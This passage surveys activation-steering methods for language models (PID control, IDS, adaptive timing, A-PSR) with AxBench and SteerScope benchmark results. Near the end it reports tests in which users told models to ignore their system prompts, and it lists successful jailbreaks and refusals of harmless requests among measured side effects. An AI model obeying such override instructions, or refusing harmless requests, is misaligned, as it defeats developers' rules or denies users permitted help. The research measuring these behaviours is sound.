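Engineers often regulate a system with a PID controller, which has proportional, integral and derivative terms. A purely proportional heater produces heat in proportion to the error, the gap between the desired and actual temperatures. In a cold house it settles below the desired temperature, because with no gap it would produce no heat to replace what escapes. The remaining gap is called the steady-state error. The integral term adds up past errors and keeps increasing the heat until the gap closes, but it can overshoot. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which can reduce the overshoot.

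Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, interpret ordinary steering as a proportional controller. In their analysis, the model's layers play the role of time. The error r(k) at layer k is the average activation for target texts minus the average for the texts they want to change, which is the usual mean-difference vector. Their method replaces it with

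u(k) = K₁r(k) + K₂ Σⱼ r(j) + K₃(r(k) − r(k−1))

where the sum runs over the earlier layers and the three constants set the strength of the three terms.

Suppose the error is a single number, and each layer subtracts the push from it and adds a disturbance of 1. With K₁ = 0.5 and no other terms, an error of 4 becomes 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and settles at 2. Adding K₂ = 0.1 changes the sequence to 3, 2.1, 1.35, 0.77, 0.34, 0.05 and −0.13, so the error overshoots zero, but it later returns to zero.

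Nguyen and colleagues prove that proportional steering leaves an error if the disturbance persists. The integral term removes the part of the disturbance that a push can counteract, and adding the derivative term does not make the first overshoot larger. The proofs require the layers not to amplify errors too much, and they concern the average gap between two groups of activations, not the generated text. A steady state may take many layers to appear. One of the demonstrations used an untrained network with 150 layers, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32.

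The program calculates the vectors once, from averages over training texts, and uses them for every prompt, so this feedback doesn't respond to the text as the model writes it. LiSeCo is closer to an ordinary feedback controller in this respect because it measures the current activation.

In the toxicity tests, the models continued 1,000 prompts, and a classifier judged the continuations. Mean-AcT is the same method without the integral and derivative terms. It calculates the vector for each layer after steering the earlier layers.

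| Method | Toxic texts, Gemma 2 2B | Perplexity of its text | Toxic texts, Llama 3 8B | Perplexity of its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 6.68 | 5.80% | 5.68 |
| CAA | 1.20% | 6.85 | 1.82% | 5.50 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 6.97 | 1.21% | 5.71 |
| With all three terms | 0.51% | 7.02 | 0.72% | 6.08 |

The full controller lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 2 points. Its advantage over Mean-AcT was no larger than the standard deviation across the ten runs. The integral term adds vectors from earlier layers, which can make the steering vector longer. Comparing the methods at equal vector lengths would show whether the feedback itself helps.

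### In-distribution steering

Meeting a probe threshold can require changing the activation so much that it leaves its normal region. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in MERA, an earlier method with a formula similar to LiSeCo's. The paper's alternative, IDS, uses the largest α that keeps the activation close to the model's usual activations when it shows the target behaviour.

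To build it, they separate prompts on which the unsteered model shows the behaviour from those on which it doesn't. They reduce the activations to the principal components that account for 40% of the variance. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the target group, which adjusts for how widely the group varies in each direction. The limit is the distance within which 95% of the group falls.

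The program then finds α by solving a quadratic equation. Suppose there are two dimensions, already adjusted for spread, with the centre at (0, 0), a limit of 2 and v = (1, 0). For an activation at (−5, 1), the largest allowed α is 6.73, which moves it to (1.73, 1), on the far edge of the region. For an activation at (−5, 3), no value of α moves it into the region, so the program uses 5, which brings it closest.

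Unlike LiSeCo, IDS keeps steering even when the activation already looks right. An activation at the centre still receives an α of 2. The distance check also ignores the discarded components, so an activation can pass the check and still be unusual in those components.

Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of off-target answers that steering corrects, and it is negative if steering reduces the number of on-target answers. These are averages over the six models:

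| Method | Score, single-answer questions | Score, free text | Perplexity, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, α = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| IDS | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |

IDS had the best scores on both kinds of task, with only slightly higher perplexity than CAA. But Vogels and colleagues compared it with two fixed values, which they did not tune for each behaviour. On Gemma 2 2B, the average α across layers and positions was 0.12 to 0.33 with IDS and 0.08 with CAA at α = 1, so some of the gain may come from stronger steering. In the free-text test of refusal, CAA at α = 1 matched or beat IDS on three of the six models and had lower perplexity on all six. MERA may also have been at a disadvantage because its threshold came from a spam-detection task.

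### Sampling several strengths

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) chooses α from the similarity between the steering vector and a vector for the concept in the prompt. The program draws five candidate values from a normal distribution with mean 3 + 2.5s, where s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and a standard deviation that is smaller when s is high. At s = 0.4, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.4, while at s = 0.1 they are 3.25 and 0.95. The program then compares the candidates by how much each changes the difference between the logits of two answers.

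On ten sets of multiple-choice questions, this moved between 66% and 78% of answers in the intended direction. The average was 24.8 percentage points higher than with CAA and 16.8 points higher than with a constant set of strengths. The constant strengths ranged only from −2 to 2, so the improvement may again come partly from stronger steering. Testing five candidates and keeping the best would also help, even if the similarity provided no useful information.

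Measuring the effect of each candidate value could show that steering a prompt has the opposite of the intended effect. But nearly all the candidates are positive, so the program could rarely correct this by changing the sign. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that many prompts are still hard to steer. The method also needs two known answers to compare, which ordinary free text doesn't provide.

### Changing the strength over time

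*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes several rules that vary α from token to token. The simplest steer only the first few tokens or let α decay exponentially. With a time constant of 10 tokens, α falls to 37% of its starting value after 10 tokens and 14% after 20. Dynamic Activation Composition instead compares the next-token probabilities with and without strong trial steering, and steers weakly if they barely differ. This adapts α to the text more closely but requires extra runs of the model.

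Timing is especially important in diffusion language models, which work on all positions in parallel rather than from left to right. They typically start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, used sparse autoencoders to track when the features for a topic or sentiment become active. In MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, the topic features reached half of their growth after 2% of the steps, and the sentiment features after 23%. In DREAM, which has 7 billion parameters, all the growth came in the final quarter of the steps.

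Their method divides generation into blocks and measures the share f of the features' growth that occurs in each. In block b, the control value is

α_b = α · f_b / (largest f in any block)

so steering has full strength when the property is forming fastest and little or none when it isn't changing.

Although damage grows faster than the effect as α increases, concentrating the steering on the steps where it has the most effect can reduce the total damage. Suppose one unit of α contributes 3 to the target at one step and 1 at another, with damage of ½α² at each. A constant α of 1 contributes 4 in total and causes damage of 1.0. Values of 1.2 and 0.4 contribute the same amount but cause damage of only 0.8. If only one of the two steps contributes to the target, steering only that step causes half the damage of a constant α with the same effect.

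The following results are averages for separate tests of sentiment, topic and style. Confidence is the average probability a classifier assigns to the target, and each method uses its best acceptable α.

| Model | Unsteered perplexity | Constant α: confidence | Constant α: perplexity | Adaptive timing: confidence | Adaptive timing: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 46.0 | 89.5% | 86.3 | 89.1% | 59.7 |
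| SEDD | 48.1 | 97.7% | 83.8 | 89.1% | 48.9 |
| DREAM | 8.6 | 99.5% | 35.8 | 98.8% | 20.8 |

On MDLM and DREAM, adaptive timing greatly reduced perplexity with almost no loss of control. On SEDD, some of the improvement came with weaker control. On LLaDA, Zhou and colleagues used a judge's fluency ratings because repetitive text had misleadingly low perplexity. Adaptive timing raised fluency from 2.56 to 2.97 out of 5 but lowered confidence from 95.0% to 84.8%. It did not help DREAM when they steered several properties at once. Perplexity was about 64 with either method, and fluency was lower with adaptive timing.

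The schedule also made the choice of α matter less. Using one α for all seven combinations of properties, instead of the best value for each, reduced average confidence by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points with adaptive timing and by 1.4 to 9.2 points with constant steering. The schedule comes from average behaviour, so it doesn't respond to an individual text.

Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, use a method for diffusion models that does respond to the current text. The user supplies a reference text with the desired sentiment or other property. At each steered step, the program runs the model on a partly masked copy of the reference as well as on the new text, then updates the new text's activations:

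h ← h + α(A(h_ref) − A(h))

Here A averages the activations of neighbouring tokens, which preserves broad properties better than exact wording. The steering weakens as the new text becomes more like the reference, as in a proportional controller. With similar compute, the method improved attribute accuracy over other methods by 10 to 60 percentage points. However, the averages can capture properties other than the target, so a reference chosen for its sentiment may also influence the topic.

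### What the adaptive rules require

All of these methods need something that a fixed α doesn't, and all still leave at least one number for the developer to choose:

| Method | What the push responds to | Extra requirements | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | Current activation | Labelled texts and a probe for each layer | Threshold p |
| PID steering | Average activations in training texts | Vectors calculated layer by layer | Three constants, and α |
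| IDS | Current activation | Examples of the model's own behaviour, and their spread at each layer | Distance limit and share of variance |
| Concept-aware sampling | Concept in the prompt | A concept vector, two known answers and trial runs | Settings of the normal distribution |
| Adaptive timing | Stage of generation | Sparse autoencoders and sample texts | Overall α |
| ILRR | Current gap from the reference | A reference text and a second run at each steered step | α |

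Adapting the strength also can't correct a poor direction. If moving along w makes the text more toxic on some prompt, LiSeCo will still move that way until the probe's estimate reaches p, and the intervention will look successful by that estimate.

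## Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A single score can make steering look as good as prompting when it isn't. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering matched prompting on personality traits, but the steered text was much less coherent overall. A fair comparison uses the same targets, questions and judge for every method, and measures any damage to the text as well as the intended effect.

A fair comparison also needs the whole trade-off curve for each method. Suppose a prompt scores 1.0 out of 2 for the target and 1.8 for relevance to the question, while a steering vector at α = 4 scores 1.2 and 1.5. Neither is better on both counts. If the vector scores 1.0 and 1.7 at α = 3, the prompt is better at equal strength, but if it scores 1.0 and 1.9, the vector is better. Testing only at α = 4 can't distinguish these cases. Researchers who have to pick one α should pick it on separate examples,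 as Raj did. Otherwise they test the vector many times on the evaluation examples and the prompt only once.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts come from automatically written labels for sparse-autoencoder features. The model has to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean:

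score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any part is 0

The harmonic mean of 2, 1 and 2 is 1.5. For scores of 2, 0 and 2 it is 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. The reciprocal of a score grows without limit as the score approaches zero, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for one near zero. Suppose half of a method's answers are about the bridge but off-topic, and the other half are good but don't mention the bridge. The method scores 0 overall because every answer has a zero among its three scores.

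For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, choosing the best strength on five and testing it on the other five. For prompting, another language model wrote one prompt per concept, with no strength to tune. Prompting still had the highest average score, 0.89. LoReFT, which fine-tunes small corrections to the activations, scored 0.74 and LoRA scored 0.62. The best steering vector, a trained one called ReFT-r1, scored 0.54. Mean differences scored 0.24 and sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.17.

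Steering with the weights of a linear probe scored only 0.10, although the probes were among the best methods for detecting the concepts in text. This agrees with earlier evidence from ITI that a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be poor for steering it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the poor result for sparse autoencoders. They found that sparse autoencoder features score close to LoRA when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. Wu and colleagues had already attributed part of the poor result to the automatic labels.

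The result also depends on which concepts are tested. Xu and colleagues tested targets ranging from a broad tone to an exact word, and averaged the scores over sentiment, personality and language features. On Gemma 2 9B, the trained vector scored 2.94 out of 4 for broad targets, close to prompting at about 3.0, but only 1.72 for exact wording. For the manner of expressing a personality trait, it scored 3.48, higher than both kinds of prompt (3.21 and 3.27). Xu and colleagues suggest that prompting often scores higher on AxBench partly because so many of the benchmark's concepts are narrow.

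### Setting the strength for each token

Several later methods narrowed the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Their method, RePS, trains each vector so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more likely, and removing the activation's component along it makes the answer without the concept more likely. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained one network on thousands of written descriptions so that it can produce vectors for descriptions that were not in its training data.

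A-PSR, from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, copies what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same response through the model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same αv everywhere. Their replacement is

h ← h + α · λ(h) · v

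λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Each layer has its own vectors v and w and its own number b, and training adjusts them jointly across all layers. Training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produces. The prompt is needed only during training, and α then scales every push by the same factor. At α = 2, a token for which w·h + b is 1.5 receives a push of 3v, and a token for which it is −0.5 receives none.

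*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that extracts steering vectors from one dataset and tunes only their context-dependent strengths on another.

These are AxBench scores at layer 20, where the concepts also come from. Methods marked "several layers" act on more than one layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR (several layers) | 0.87 | 1.12 |
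| Same training, equal strength at every token (several layers) | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| LoReFT (several layers) | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| LoRA (several layers) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| RePS vector | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Mean difference | 0.18 | 0.32 |

A-PSR beats the prompt on both models, but varying the strength by token accounts for only 0.07 to 0.09 of its score (second row). Acting on every layer matters more, since the single-layer version, S-PSR, scored 0.37 and 0.90 with the same training objective. Scores are comparable only within one set-up. For example, mean-difference vectors scored more than three times as high on Gemma 2 9B in the tests of SPLIT as they do here.

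Heyman and Vandeputte ran a stricter comparison on three undesirable traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each steering method, they adjusted α until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text, then compared the trait scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, A-PSR and prompting both scored 96, while single-layer mean differences scored 30. On Qwen 2.5 7B, A-PSR scored 84, prompting 72 and single-layer mean differences 35.

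### SteerScope

AxBench checks for only two kinds of damage, while SteerScope, the test suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, checks for eleven, including losses in knowledge and mathematics, social bias, successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. SteerScope's other four metrics cover the strength of the target, transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The paper compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models, with up to 14 values of α for each adjustable method. It tests prompting, LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning at one setting each, although a LoRA correction can also be scaled.

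The composite side effect is the average loss across eleven metrics, with each loss expressed as a fraction of the metric's full range. At its chosen α, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

At every α where a steering method expressed the target more strongly than the main prompt, it also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR did reach higher concept scores than the prompt, so the prompt was not better on both measures.

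The trade-off is visible in a separate test of the smaller model on 50 concepts, with English instructions. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
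| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |

A-PSR raises the concept score by 0.35 more than the prompt does and lowers relevance by 0.37 more, yet its combined score is higher. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which depends most on the lowest component. For an unsteered answer, that is almost always the concept score, so a method can raise the combined score by improving the concept score even if relevance falls.

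The task also causes some loss of relevance. Under the instructions for writing the prompts, the concept should appear even where it seems out of context. For example, an answer about tax returns that must also discuss a bridge has less room for tax returns.

Changing a prompt's wording can give coarse control over the strength of an effect. A blunter prompt in SteerScope instructs the model to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. On the larger model, this raised the concept gain from 1.08 to 1.45, but it also raised the relevance loss from 0.04 to 0.51. A-PSR had a concept gain of 1.41 and a relevance loss of only 0.20, so it was the better way to get a very strong effect, at least on this measure.

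The composite score weights different harms equally, so a loss of fluency counts as much as a proportionally equal rise in successful jailbreaks. To test whether the result depended on this choice, the researchers drew a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, on both models, no other method beat the main prompt on both target strength and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, that share dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. For a developer who cares mainly about one harm, the curve for that harm is therefore more useful than the composite score.

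The scores for concept, relevance and fluency come from one judge, GPT-4o-mini. In a check for AxBench, its ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of five people, whose ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another. The judge is about as good as another person, but people don't agree closely on these scores.

In SteerScope, most of the methods that train a direction to produce the target also did much better than those that take one from activation statistics or a ready-made sparse autoencoder. Among the latter, only the mean difference improved the smaller model's combined score by more than 0.1. Steering with the weights of a linear probe, which is trained only to recognise the target, improved the score by just 0.09.

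### Training data and other languages

The trained methods in SteerScope normally used 144 labelled examples per concept. With fewer examples, HyperSteer and mean differences lost a smaller share of their full effect than A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 did. HyperSteer's network learns from all the concepts together, so a few examples of each still add up to a large training set. On the smaller model, mean differences had little effect even with all 144 examples.

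A-PSR's lead over prompting depends on this data. With 24 examples per concept, it improved the combined score less than the prompt, which needs no examples. The gains were 0.63 versus 0.79 on the smaller model and 0.91 versus 1.06 on the larger one. A-PSR's gain also depended on which 24 examples it received, and its standard deviation across five sets was 0.12 for a typical concept on the smaller model.

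To measure transfer, the researchers built each control from the usual training data and tested it on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average gain in combined score in these languages divided by the gain in English:

| Method | Retention, Gemma 2 2B | Retention, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 |
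| LoReFT | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HyperSteer | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| RePS vector | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.88 |

Steering usually still produced the concept after the change of language, and most of the loss came from answers becoming less relevant and less fluent. With mean differences on the smaller model, the concept gain stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. An α chosen on English text can therefore be too high for other languages even when the target score looks the same.

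### Larger models and other layers

Both benchmarks rest mainly on two small models from 2024. Wu and colleagues also tested RePS on the newer Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. All the trained methods in this table use the RePS objective:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Steering vector | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
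| LoRA | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The Gemma 3 tests used 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so the rise from left to right is not purely an effect of size. Within each column, the vector scored 82% to 83% of the prompt's score, which suggests that vectors still work on larger models but continue to trail prompting. The two fine-tuning methods fell behind the vector on the larger models, though Wu and colleagues think a wider search for training settings might have helped these methods. Heyman and Vandeputte's largest model had 9 billion parameters, so A-PSR's lead over prompting is untested at these sizes.

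The figures for Gemma 2 come from layer 20, and the ranking can reverse at another layer. At layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter model, with concepts taken from that layer, the RePS vector scored 0.76 and the prompt 0.70. At layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the vector scored 0.62 and the prompt 1.07. SteerScope tests single-layer methods only at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% through the larger one. Differences between its results for the two models may therefore come from the layer's relative depth as well as from model size.

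*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* reports that CAA had less effect on larger Llama 2 models, and suggests that the extra computation in those models outweighs the vector's effect. But its fitted curve has three constants and is based on only three models, so it is weak evidence for what happens at other sizes.

### Choosing between a scalar and a prompt

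The main argument for prompting is that it needs only text access, so it works on closed models, and a developer can change the target by editing a sentence. It also harms performance least when a moderate effect is enough. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer and judged that prompting offered the better balance for practical use because it left accuracy intact.

A scalar allows finer adjustment than rewording a prompt, takes up no context, and can reach stronger effects. It also accepts negative values, which Wu and colleagues used to suppress concepts. They scored suppression like steering but with the concept score reversed. In ordinary use, a prompt that forbade the concept outscored a negative α, 1.30 to 1.04 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.26 to 1.03 on Gemma 3 27B.

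The steering vector overtook the prompt when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On 20 rules of the kind a system prompt might contain, the vector scored 0.87 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.73 on the larger one, while the prompt scored 0.43 and 0.28. A model that follows instructions well also follows a user's instruction to ignore earlier ones, but a user who can only type text can't remove the vector.

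Developers with access to the activations can also combine steering with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on formatting instructions, with α fixed at 1. Using S-PSR alongside the prompt raised the share of instructions the models followed from 73% to 90% on Phi-3 mini, from 67% to 83% on Gemma 2 2B, from 62% to 86% on Mistral 7B and from 86% to 93% on Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100, with the largest loss on Mistral.
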